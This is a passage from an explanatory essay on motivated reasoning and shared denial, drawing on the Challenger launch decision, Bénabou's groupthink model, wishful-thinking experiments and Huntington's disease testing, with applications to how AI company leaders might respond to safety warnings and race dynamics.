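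That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, that a joint failure could cost lives. Marshall also placed a formal constraint on further launches because of seal damage. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger.

The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the night before the launch, when forecasters expected about 26°F at liftoff. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again, with photographs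 and a sketch, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol usually had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that night it had to show that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. Demanding more proof of bad news than of good news is typical of motivated reasoning. But the commission found that Thiokol's managers gave way to accommodate a major customer, which they could have done without believing anything false.

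Some of the error was probably honest. The managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. Across all 24 flights, three of the 20 at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. Boisjoly badly wanted to stop the launch, yet he told the others on the call that he had no data to quantify his concern. Since people on both sides seem to have missed the comparison, hope is unlikely to explain the mistake.

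### How denial spreads

In a meeting, people's beliefs may depend on what their colleagues do, which optimal expectations and the other models of a single developer cannot describe. In *Groupthink* (2013), Bénabou asks when one person's denial makes other people's more likely. A 2008 draft of the paper opens with Feynman's puzzle about NASA management's "fantastic faith in the machinery".

The model has three stages. Everyone on a shared project first sees the same signal, which is good with probability q. A person who gets bad news can face it or can deny it, at a mental cost of m. Each person then decides whether to work on the project, which costs c, and meanwhile enjoys or dreads what they expect to happen. Finally the results arrive, and each person receives

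θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

Here θ is the project's value, which is θH after good news and θL after bad. A person's result depends on their own work with weight α and on everyone else's with weight 1 − α. Bénabou assumes that people who know the news is bad stop working and that everyone else keeps working.

Suppose the news is bad and a share λ of the others face it. A realist stops working but still lives with what the deniers do, which comes to (1 − α)(1 − λ)θL. This counts once when it happens and once beforehand, as dread, with weight s. A denier pays m and c and makes the outcome worse or better by their own work. In return, the denier spends the wait believing, with confidence r, that the news was good and that everyone's work will bring θH. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, subtracting the realist's total from the denier's gives

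gain from denial = s·r·[θH − θL + (1 − α)·λ·θL] − [m + c − (1 + s)·α·θL]

The first part is the comfort of denial and the second is the loss it causes. Other people's attitudes enter only through λ, in the term (1 − α)·λ·θL. If carrying on after bad news does harm, θL is negative, and each person who switches from realism to denial makes denial more attractive to the rest. Colleagues who press on with a bad project make the truth worse and harder to face, so denial spreads. If carrying on still does some good, θL is positive. The deniers' work then makes the truth easier to face, which discourages others from joining them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

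Nobody in the model copies or learns from anyone else. Everyone sees the same signal, so circulating the evidence more widely would not help.

When denial is contagious, a group can settle into shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right side is the harm done by other people's denial. The left side reflects self-doubt. People who know they bury bad news can't fully trust a memory of good news, so it comforts them less. Suppose a good project is worth 10, a bad one is worth −5, and half of each person's result depends on the others. If good news had a 90 percent chance, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2.5, so both outcomes are possible. If it had a 50 percent chance, the left side is 7.5 and the condition fails. Projects with a large upside and a small chance of disaster are therefore the most prone to shared denial, and Bénabou specifically mentions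 new and complex technologies. People who can't easily leave or sell their stake are also more prone to it, because their fate depends more on what others do.

More alarming evidence, meaning a worse θL, makes people's own mistakes more harmful to them, which can end a group's denial. But it also makes the deniers' mistakes more frightening. Bénabou finds that this fear can outweigh the first effect when people's fates are closely tied or bad news had seemed very unlikely. A previously realistic group may then fall into denial.

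A variant of the model covers information avoidance, which optimal expectations could not explain. In this variant, people never forget bad news, but they dislike learning their fate early. When other people's ignorance increases the risk to everyone, learning the truth becomes more frightening, and avoidance can spread in the same way as denial.

### Two companies receive a warning

The same reasoning can apply between companies. Suppose the leaders of two AI companies are warned that a training method they both use may produce systems nobody can control. To use invented numbers, leaders who ignore the warning carry on and lose 2 through their own worse decisions. Leaders who accept it slow down, but suffer dread equal to half the loss they expect from the danger. That loss is 2 if the rival also slows down and 6 if it doesn't.

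| Response to the warning | Cost if the rival faces it | Cost if the rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Face it | 1 | 3 |
| Ignore it | 2 | 2 |

Leaders do better by matching their rival, facing the warning if the rival faces it (1 is less than 2) and ignoring it if the rival ignores it (2 is less than 3). Both outcomes are therefore stable, and an outsider could not tell from the warning alone which one would follow.

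The table leaves out the expected loss because leaders bear it whatever they choose to believe. Adding it brings each company's total to 3 when both face the warning and 8 when both ignore it. Shared denial is far worse, but if one company's leaders abandoned it alone, their total would rise to 9, because they would still suffer from the rival's conduct and would also dread it.

The result holds only if dread has a moderate weight. If leaders felt less than a third of the expected loss as dread, they would face the warning whatever the rival did. If they felt more than the full expected loss as dread, they would always ignore it. A penalty of more than 1 for carrying on after a warning would also end shared denial, because the loss from ignoring the warning would then be more than 3.

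Now suppose the warning is that a safety tool both companies are developing will work less well than they hoped, though it is still worth having. The expected loss is 2 if the rival ignores the warning and carries on with the tool, and 6 if the rival faces the warning and gives up. With the other costs unchanged, leaders face the warning when the rival ignores it and ignore it when the rival faces it. One company's excessive faith in the tool makes the other's leaders more realistic, so the two companies cannot both be in denial.

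Bénabou points out that optimism can help founders start a company and then become dangerous once the company has grown and the stakes are high. An AI company could therefore succeed early on because of the same optimism that later makes its safety judgments worse.

Parts of the model have better support than the whole. Experiments had shown that individuals react less to bad news about themselves than to good news, but Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. The evidence that denial spreads within groups came from case studies and official inquiries, including the two into the space shuttle accidents.

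### Leaders and dissenters

In a hierarchy, workers can lose their jobs if their manager invests too optimistically, but the manager loses little if workers try harder than the facts justify. Workers therefore have much more reason to share their manager's denial than the manager has to share theirs. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance is large enough, workers follow their manager, whether the manager always denies bad news or always faces it. Workers influence the manager only when both are in partial denial.

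Challenger does not fit this well. If denial had spread from managers to engineers, the engineers should have come to share management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000, but their own estimate was about a thousand times higher. Their alarm also counts against the earlier worked example, in which people with little control over a danger had the most reason to dismiss it. Bénabou's model does allow for dissenters who care less about comfort or have different stakes, but it provides no way to identify them in advance.

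The model doesn't fit the top of the hierarchy any better. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had heard that some people at Thiokol were concerned, but testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all its engineers opposed the flight. In the model, everyone sees the bad signal and some people deny it, but at NASA the signal stopped at Marshall, where a manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it up. Shared denial might explain what Marshall's managers did with the warning, but not what the officials above them did, because the warning never reached them.

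The model's account of dissent seems closer to what happened. In the model, if people are already committed to a harmful project and hope matters enough to them, reminding them of the bad news makes everyone feel worse, so they refuse to listen or turn on the messenger. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

Before any news arrives, the same people would want to protect anyone who brings bad news. Denial brings no extra comfort on average across good and bad times, because people who know that their organisation buries bad news also enjoy good news less. But denial takes effort, and carrying on despite bad news does damage. An organisation therefore gains by committing in advance to hear dissent, for example through an official devil's advocate or legal protection for whistleblowers. People also have less reason to deny bad news if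 they expect it to resurface anyway. The argument is weaker for people who are unaware of their own bias. They enjoy good news without suspicion, so denial could leave them better off on average.

Challenger's engineers were free to object. Hardy testified that nobody on the call was kept from making a point, and Boisjoly said he had his say. But this freedom was of little use once they had to prove that the motor would fail. Boisjoly also testified that he disagreed with parts of the final case for launching, so the silence at the end of the call did not mean everyone agreed.

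Pressure to conform could produce the same silence without any self-deception. Bénabou replies that leaders have also ignored credible private warnings, such as a vice president's memo to the head of the energy company Enron, and that people who are only pretending to agree should act on their real beliefs when nobody is watching. The Challenger record provides no way to test the second point, because the managers who approved the launch were not going to be aboard.

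### Racing with accurate beliefs

Rival companies can also disregard a danger together when none of their leaders is mistaken about it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The first to deploy takes almost everything. If the system goes wrong, both suffer the same catastrophe. A player is indifferent between leading and following when

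prize for leading − expected catastrophe = prize for following − expected catastrophe

The catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so its size has no effect on the decision to race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains 10, the loser gains nothing, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. The expected value is 10 − 20 = −10 for leading and −20 for following. Each player would rather lead, though both would be better off at zero if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the values would be −30 and −40, and leading would still be better by 10. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because deployment has an expected loss under more conditions, while the advantage of being first stays the same.

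Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not slow the race, but that liability for unsafe deployment could. Sharing the prize could also slow it by making second place more bearable. In the two-player model, liability has to reach twice the loss one player would suffer, because a player who deploys too early also endangers the other.

The catastrophe cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever holds back. If following instead of leading cut its probability from 20 to 10 percent, following would be worth −10, the same as leading, and with any larger catastrophe, following would be better. Tan also assumes that the rival is already accelerating and will not stop. According to Tan, a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon looked at the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being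 first.

Either model could therefore explain why two AI companies slow down together or race together. Their leaders' private estimates of the danger would help to tell which one applies. When a rival presses ahead with something dangerous, a leader who judges the risk realistically should become more worried, while a leader in Bénabou's model may become calmer. The remedies also differ, because better evidence about the danger would not help Tan's players, who already know how bad it is.

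### Getting used to the damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) concludes that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. The people who approved the launch were conforming to the standards that had developed. As Psych Safety summarises her conclusion, no one broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Vaughan had gone to the Challenger archives looking for misconduct, and she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

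Feynman had noticed the same drift. Reviewers took each successful flight with damaged O-rings as evidence that the next would be safe, and he compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Gas had once burnt a third of the way through a ring's radius. Because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the rings were not designed to burn at all, and Feynman answered that a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety factor.

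The engine's turbine blades had a similar history. NASA's original rule allowed parts to run for half as long as test samples had survived. After cracks appeared in the blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Some people then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

People can gradually come to accept a risk without being hopeful. Each successful flight is some evidence of safety, and a person with no stake could honestly give it too much weight. But in Feynman's account, the standards slipped in the direction that kept flights on schedule, as they would if people were motivated to keep flying. Vaughan also allows for the influence of pressure, telling Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that outside circumstances "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways".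 If those pressures shaped what managers came to regard as normal, gradual acceptance may be one way motivated optimism works, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

The claim that nobody broke the rules can be challenged. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint, but the commission found that NASA's procedures required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management. Managers at that level apparently never heard of this one. Even so, Vaughan's explanation accounts for the years of flying with damaged seals better than the idea of a sudden reckless gamble does. It explains less about the final night, when Thiokol's engineers refused to treat the cold as normal and their managers overruled them.

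Feynman found one part of the shuttle program where standards had not slipped. A separate team tested the flight software as if it were a customer looking for the developers' mistakes, and everyone treated an error found in testing as serious. These programmers worked for the same agency, under the same pressure for funds and flights, so pressure alone does not explain what happened to the seals. Software is easier than a rocket to test until it fails, which may explain part of the difference. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests too, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the program.

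## Experiments on wishful thinking about shocks and losses

Nobody can tell from the Challenger record whether Thiokol's managers would have judged the seals differently if they had cared less about pleasing NASA. In a laboratory, researchers can change what people want to be true while keeping the evidence the same. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), using five experiments with 1,714 participants, most of whom were threatened with an electric shock or a loss of money.

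### A pattern that could bring a shock

The first experiment took place in Amsterdam with 60 people. Each wore a device on one wrist that gave brief shocks, which the experimenters had adjusted until the person rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10. In each round, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant had to say whether the stripes tilted left or right. If they tilted in one direction, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and if they tilted in the other, there was no shock.

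Participants knew in advance which tilt was dangerous. The instructions stressed that their answers affected only their prize money, not whether they received a shock. Someone who cared only about the money would therefore report what they saw, but someone who wanted to stop worrying had a reason to believe that the stripes had tilted the safe way. That belief would make them less accurate when the pattern was dangerous and more accurate when it was safe.

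Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. The dangerous direction changed from round to round, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce a difference. The later experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | What people judged | What they stood to lose | Participants | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
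|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | Tilt of one striped patch | £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 |
| 3 | Overall tilt of eight patches shown in turn | £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
| 4 | Whether 100 dots were mostly red or mostly blue | £1 | 407 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | Tilt of one striped patch | £0.50 | 300 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | Tilt of one striped patch | A possible gain of £0.50 | 300 | about −5 |

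Across the first four experiments, people were right 78.1 percent of the time on safe patterns and 69.8 percent on dangerous ones. Guessing would make them right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. The gap also appeared when the first experiment was repeated with 50 people.

Distraction caused by fear probably doesn't explain the results. It should reduce accuracy overall, but average accuracy was almost identical with and without a threat in Experiment 4, and the threat lowered it by only 2.7 points in Experiment 2. A mistaken belief that answering "safe" would protect them, despite the instructions, also seems unlikely to explain participants' answers. When the researchers asked afterwards what had caused the losses, 81 percent of participants answered correctly. The gap was 8.3 points among these participants and 9.7 among the rest, a difference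 small enough to be due to chance.

People may have guessed the answer they hoped for without believing it, which is harder to rule out. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, found support for this kind of biased guessing in five experiments of their own. In the Amsterdam experiment, though, participants also earned money for reporting accurately how confident they were. People who were only guessing should have reported about 50 percent confidence, which would have left little bias in those reports, but the bias was about as large there as in the answers. The online experiments did not collect confidence reports, so guessing could account for part of the larger gaps.

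### What the bias should depend on

To predict when the bias would be large, Engelmann and colleagues combined the trade-off in optimal expectations with a mental cost of self-deception. Suppose a person shifts their belief by an amount d from what they saw towards the safe answer. Their model then uses these quantities:

- Z is how bad the shock or loss would be.
- q is the chance of it happening if the dangerous pattern appeared, which was one in three in the first four experiments.
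- σ is how strongly the person feels the prospect beforehand.
- M is the prize for accuracy.
- λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which is greater when the evidence is clear.

The shift reduces anxiety by σqZ·d. Under the payment rule in the first experiment, it also lowers the expected prize by M·d²/2, and the mental cost is λ·d². The person therefore chooses d to maximise

σqZ·d − M·d²/2 − λ·d²

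At the maximum, a slightly larger shift brings as much extra cost as extra comfort, so σqZ = (M + 2λ)·d. Dividing gives d = σqZ/(M + 2λ). A person who has seen the dangerous pattern lowers their belief in the right answer by d, and a person who has seen the safe pattern raises it by d. The total gap, W, is twice as large:

W = 2σqZ/(M + 2λ)

With invented values of σqZ = 0.1, M = 1 and λ = 0.5, W is 0.2/2, or 10 percentage points. Someone whose unbiased confidence in the right answer was 70 percent would report 65 percent if that answer was the frightening one and 75 percent if it was the safe one. Raising M to 3 makes W 0.2/4, so tripling the prize should halve the gap to 5 points.

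The formula also implies that the gap should grow when the loss is worse or when the pattern is harder to read.

### Which predictions held up

The prediction about ambiguity was correct in all four experiments. In the first, the gap was about 2.5 points for patterns that were easy or moderately hard to read, and about 8 points for the hardest. This is also evidence against the distraction explanation, because people should be most frightened, and so most distracted, when they can clearly see that the pattern is dangerous.

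Paying people for accuracy affected the gap much less than the formula predicts. In Experiment 1, the top prize rose from €1 to €20, which with the invented values should cut the gap from 10 points to about 1. It shrank by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. In Experiment 2, the bonus rose from £0.10 to £8, and the gap was 16.6 points with the low bonus and 17.0 with the high one. People had noticed the bonus, because they took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder, but the patch had already disappeared and they couldn't look at it again.

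The formula could accommodate this result if λ were so large that the bonus hardly mattered, but then a worse loss should still widen the gap in proportion. In Experiment 2, the larger loss was fifty times the smaller one. It raised people's average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This test is weaker than it looks, because each loss was a fifth of the money the person had started with, so the larger one may not have felt anything like fifty times as bad. Even so, neither the cost of being wrong nor the size of the threat had the effect the formula predicts.

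In Experiment 4, people had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, so they could improve their evidence by counting them. Raising the bonus from £0.05 to £10 increased accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not significantly reduce the bias across the whole group. Engelmann and colleagues then divided participants by how often they said they had counted. The 38 percent who sometimes counted were significantly less biased when the bonus was high. The 9 percent who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and had little bias to reduce. For the 53 percent who never counted, a higher bonus made no difference.

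People chose whether to count, so those who always counted may have been less prone to wishful thinking anyway. The result for occasional counters is more persuasive because it compares the same people under two bonuses, but it relies on their own reports afterwards to identify them as occasional counters.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a false belief against the harm it will do them. In a revised model, self-deception is effortless up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and impossible beyond it. Financial incentives reduce self-deception only if they lead people to gather clearer evidence. This model is close to Caplin and Leahy's later theory, in which evidence restrains optimism, and very different from optimal expectations, in which the harm from bad decisions restrains it.

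### Losses and gains

The fifth experiment tested whether hope distorts judgment as much as fear does. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time one of the two patterns appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, so they differed only in whether the payments were described as losses or gains.

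People in the loss group reported more anxiety and less excitement, and their gap was about 14 points. In the gain group, wishful thinking would have made people more accurate when the profitable pattern appeared, but they were about 5 points less accurate. This looks like pessimism, but it may have been a kind of insurance, because a person who answers that no gain is coming wins the accuracy bonus exactly when they miss the gain. The effect was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, and so had less use for insurance.

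For AI developers, this suggests looking more at what they fear losing than at the fortune they hope to make. The two can be hard to separate. Once a company has announced a launch, for example, the team may see the launch as something it already has and could lose because of a bad test result.

### A history of mixed results

Before these experiments, the evidence for wishful thinking was weaker than commonly believed. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, called it "surprisingly thin". They reviewed only studies in which the experimenter had varied how desirable an outcome was. This excluded studies that found only that people were optimistic or that they expected what they wanted, since a link between preference and expectation can have other causes. In the 1932 US presidential election, for example, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted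 that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. These voters may have come to favour the candidate they expected to win, or the same news may have shaped both their preference and their forecast.

In that narrower set, according to Engelmann and colleagues' summary, people tended to predict the outcome they wanted, but their probability estimates showed no such bias. *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, a later review by the same two psychologists, also reports a difference between the two kinds of judgment. If this applies to AI companies, a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model is safe would be more open to wishful thinking than a numerical estimate of its risk.

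Guy Mayraz tested for wishful thinking with 145 Oxford students in a 2011 paper titled *Wishful Thinking*, like Caplin and Leahy's. The students predicted the future price of wheat from charts of past prices. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, "bakers" earned more if it turned out low, and both groups received a bonus for accuracy. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than bakers'. The difference was £635 on the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the others.

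Optimal expectations predicts that multiplying the bonus by five will cut the bias to a fifth of its size. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5, the difference between farmers and bakers rose instead, from £298 to £645. The increase could be due to chance, but the data ruled out the predicted fall.

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online and found the opposite result, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. Only farmers with a high tolerance for risk were too optimistic. It is hard to know how much this counts against Mayraz, because the researchers describe only a participation fee and a $10 reward for accuracy, which leaves it unclear whether participants' real earnings depended on the price. If they did, cautious participants may have been insuring themselves, as in the gain group above. If they did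 not, the study left out the motive that Mayraz was testing. The same researchers did find optimism in a separate experiment in which cattle producers predicted bull prices, but it disappeared when they gave the producers more information about the animals.

In another experiment, described in *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, Coutts (2015) had people judge how likely they were to win prizes. He reported that they were too optimistic, and that paying them more for accuracy increased their optimism. He took this as support for a theory in which the mental effort of distorting reality limits optimism. In the version published in 2019, he was more cautious and concluded that such theories fail to explain how beliefs respond to money. Engelmann and colleagues read that version as containing evidence of wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

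Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found no bias. A computer secretly chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, and the other with the colours reversed. Some participants would receive £10 if it had chosen the first urn and £0.10 if it had chosen the second. They watched a series of draws and estimated the probability of each urn after every draw. Good and bad draws moved their estimates about equally, and on average the estimates were close to what Bayes' rule requires. The experiment involved only gains, and it offered little opportunity for self-deception because anyone could work out exactly how much a blue ball should count.

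Most earlier experiments involved gains, and Engelmann and colleagues think this helps explain why the findings were mixed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Mayraz's farmers and bakers also had only gains at stake.

Researchers also disagree about whether wishful thinking affects how people respond to bad news about their own lives. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people changed their estimates less after bad news about future life events than after good news. Engelmann and colleagues write that this research did not experimentally vary what people wanted, and that critics including Shah and Burton argue that standard Bayesian updating can explain the results. For example, a non-smoker may have good reason to barely change their estimate of their own lung cancer risk after learning that the average risk is higher. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported the same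 lopsided updating for neutral life events, which people neither hope for nor dread. A developer who reacts weakly to a worrying report is therefore not necessarily in denial.

The results of paying people for accuracy are more consistent. Mayraz, Coutts, and Engelmann and colleagues all found that making mistakes more expensive did not alone reduce the bias. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study by Simmons and Massey in which offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not eliminate their overconfidence in their team. They mention one exception, an experiment by Zimmermann in which payment reduced bias in what people remembered.

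### From a striped patch to a safety test

Evidence about AI safety is more like the hardest patterns in these experiments than like balls drawn from an urn. When a model refuses a dangerous request in most tests but not all, nobody can calculate exactly how much each refusal should count. The unwelcome interpretation also means a loss, either of the launch or of something much worse. Engelmann and colleagues found the most bias under these conditions.

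If these findings apply to AI companies, paying staff for accurate risk estimates would improve the estimates only where extra work could produce better evidence. Pay should therefore help more with questions about existing models than with questions about future ones, because engineers can keep testing existing models, much as some participants counted the dots.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people are less biased when they expect someone to check their judgment against the facts. The participants in these experiments knew that each answer was right or wrong and that money depended on it. But a forecast that AI will not cause a catastrophe in the next twenty years can go unchecked for most of a career.

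Engelmann and colleagues say that the size of the effect in their experiments is unlikely to predict the bias in any particular application, and it differs fourfold even among those experiments. They suggest that the effect in the first experiment may have been small partly because the recruitment message mentioned electric shocks, so the people who signed up may have been less afraid of them. People who choose to work on a technology that others find frightening could likewise be less afraid of it. If so, a company's staff would start out less worried and have less anxiety to relieve through wishful thinking.

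Participants made each judgment within seconds, whereas a release team has weeks, which it could use to gather better evidence or to justify the conclusion it prefers. Engelmann and colleagues leave open how the length of the wait affects the bias. The bias persisted into the later rounds despite practice, and it grew in Experiment 3.

Developers can also act to reduce the danger, while the participants could only wait, and this makes developers' optimism harder to interpret. Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that people can influence, because wanting such an outcome can make it more likely, as when a runner who badly wants to win trains harder. A developer who badly wants a system to be safe may likewise have worked harder on it and so have good reason to be confident. The experiments apply best to engineers whose warnings change nothing, the group most prone to denial in the earlier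 worked example. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people deceive themselves less when they can pay to prevent the harm, which would show whether giving those engineers more power would improve their judgment.

Finally, each participant decided alone. Seybert and Bloomfield studied wishful thinking in laboratory financial markets, where people could see each other's trades. Some traders bet heavily on the outcomes they wanted. Others took those bets as a sign of favourable information and became too optimistic themselves, so trading made the bias worse. An AI developer could make the same mistake by taking a rival's launch as evidence that its tests had gone well, when the rival's leaders were only hopeful. In Bénabou's model, denial spreads without people inferring information from each other's actions in this way.

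## Declining to find out: Huntington's disease tests and wilful ignorance

Participants in the experiments on shocks and losses could misread the evidence but had to see it, whereas developers can often avoid seeing it by not running a test. Some of the best evidence about this kind of avoidance comes from families with Huntington's disease, whose members can learn from one blood test whether they will develop the illness.

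### Who takes the test

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. A genetic test, available since 1993, shows with certainty who carries the gene.

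Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a parent or other close relative with Huntington's disease and had not taken the test when they joined. Between 1999 and 2010, investigators examined participants about every nine months for signs of the disease but did not tell them the findings. They also asked participants to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to carry the gene.

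Only about 7 percent of people took the test during the study, and about 5 percent took it before showing any symptoms. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might double the cost. People became more likely to take the test as their symptoms worsened. But those without symptoms were no more likely to take it in their late fifties than in their late twenties, even though their risk of carrying the mutation falls from about 49 percent to 4 percent between those ages.

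Participants who remained untested were too optimistic about their risk of carrying the gene. Those with few symptoms put it at about 40 percent on average, when it was about 50. As the true risk rose towards 100 percent, the average estimate rose only slightly above 50. Investigators were at least 99 percent sure that some participants had the disease, yet 11 percent of these people reported no chance of carrying the gene.

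Participants also reported events in their lives over the past year. The table compares them with people who knew they did not carry the gene. A figure of +5.8 means an event was 5.8 percentage points more common, after adjusting for age, sex and education.

| Event in the past year | Certain they carry the gene | Unsure, no symptoms | Unsure, true risk above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | +5.8 | −0.7 | +3.2 |
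| Made a major financial change | +15.8 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Changed recreational activities | +11.7 | −4.8 | +1.0 |
| Pregnancy (own or partner's, under 40) | +20.0 | +6.2 | +6.0 |

People who knew they had the gene retired earlier and rearranged their finances. Unsure people mostly lived like those who knew they did not have it, even when their risk was above 90 percent. Retirement was a partial exception, and its figure is the only one in the last column that is unlikely to be due to chance. The pregnancy figures come from a very small sample. People who knew they had the gene and people who knew they did not were about equally likely to start a new job, so we can't use job changes to infer what the unsure group believed.

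### Why a standard model fits badly

Sixty percent of participants said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Only 20 percent called the financial cost an important reason for not testing, and 8 percent the time it took, though standard economic agents would decline the test only for reasons like these. Some Americans may also have feared losing their insurance after a bad result, but even in Canada, where national health care removes that worry, the testing rate was only 7 percent, compared with 5 percent in the United States.

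A standard agent would not hold such optimistic beliefs either. At a 90 percent risk, it would live as if healthy only if preparing for illness did at least nine times as much harm to someone who stayed healthy as failing to prepare did to someone who fell ill. To look for such a lopsided preference, Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late, and the answers split roughly evenly.

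The oddest behaviour is that many people take the test after noticing symptoms, when they hardly need it. In this study, 30 percent of those who acknowledged symptoms had taken it, and in another dataset 75 percent of untested people who noticed symptoms later took it. They may want proof for a disability claim, but knowing earlier would have let them plan their lives, which presumably matters more.

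In Oster and colleagues' version of optimal expectations, the test has a second cost, because people who know the result can no longer believe what they like. Suppose that a healthy life has a value of 1, p is the risk of carrying the gene, Ω is the harm from being ill and unprepared, δ is the weight on anticipation and C is the cost of the test. For someone who would otherwise live as if healthy,

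value of the test = p·Ω − p·δ − C

The result is bad with probability p. The person can then prepare, which saves Ω, but loses the pleasure of expecting a healthy life, which has weight δ. If Ω is 0.9 and δ is 0.8, the test is worth only 0.05 at a 50 percent risk, before subtracting its cost. It would be worth 0.45 to someone who got no pleasure from that expectation. At a 90 percent risk its value rises to 0.09, which fits the finding that symptoms prompt testing. A person already certain of being ill has no hope to lose, so even a modest practical use can justify the test.

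This seems to contradict Spiegler's proof that people with optimal expectations never avoid information, but Oster and colleagues change the order of events. Their agents decide whether to take the test while they still know the true risk, and only then adopt a comforting belief. So the theory requires people to know enough about the danger to avoid the test, and then to put that knowledge out of mind.

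### What else could explain the optimism

The disease itself can prevent people from noticing that they are ill. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain involved in recognising one's own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities while rating other people's accurately. In one study they describe, researchers followed people who already knew they carried the gene, and half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. These people had already learned the bad news from a test, so avoiding it cannot be why they missed the symptoms.

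Klinowski and Paulsen also find a pattern in the original data that the model cannot produce. The model predicts that people will stop believing they are safe as their symptoms become severe, but the share of people reporting no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms.

This objection is strongest for the most striking cases, such as the 11 percent. It is much weaker for participants without the gene, who avoided the test too. Oster and colleagues also found that people with mild symptoms barely revised their estimates, and cite similar behaviour in diseases that leave awareness intact. Women who test positive for a gene that causes breast cancer get more screening, while those who test negative carry on as before, which suggests that untested women had been acting as if they were negative. This evidence covers only behaviour, because nobody measured what the women believed.

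Even a healthy person might have honestly missed the early signs, since the investigators didn't share their findings. Oster and colleagues allowed for this with a rough estimate of how often people notice such symptoms. People can also decline the test for someone else's sake. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists worry about the impact on children and fear of a bad result among the common reasons. Mayraz's theory of wishful thinking, which has no trade-off between comfort and bad decisions, explains most of the data about as well. The study by Oster and colleagues therefore gives good evidence that many people would rather not know, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

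### Ignorance as an excuse

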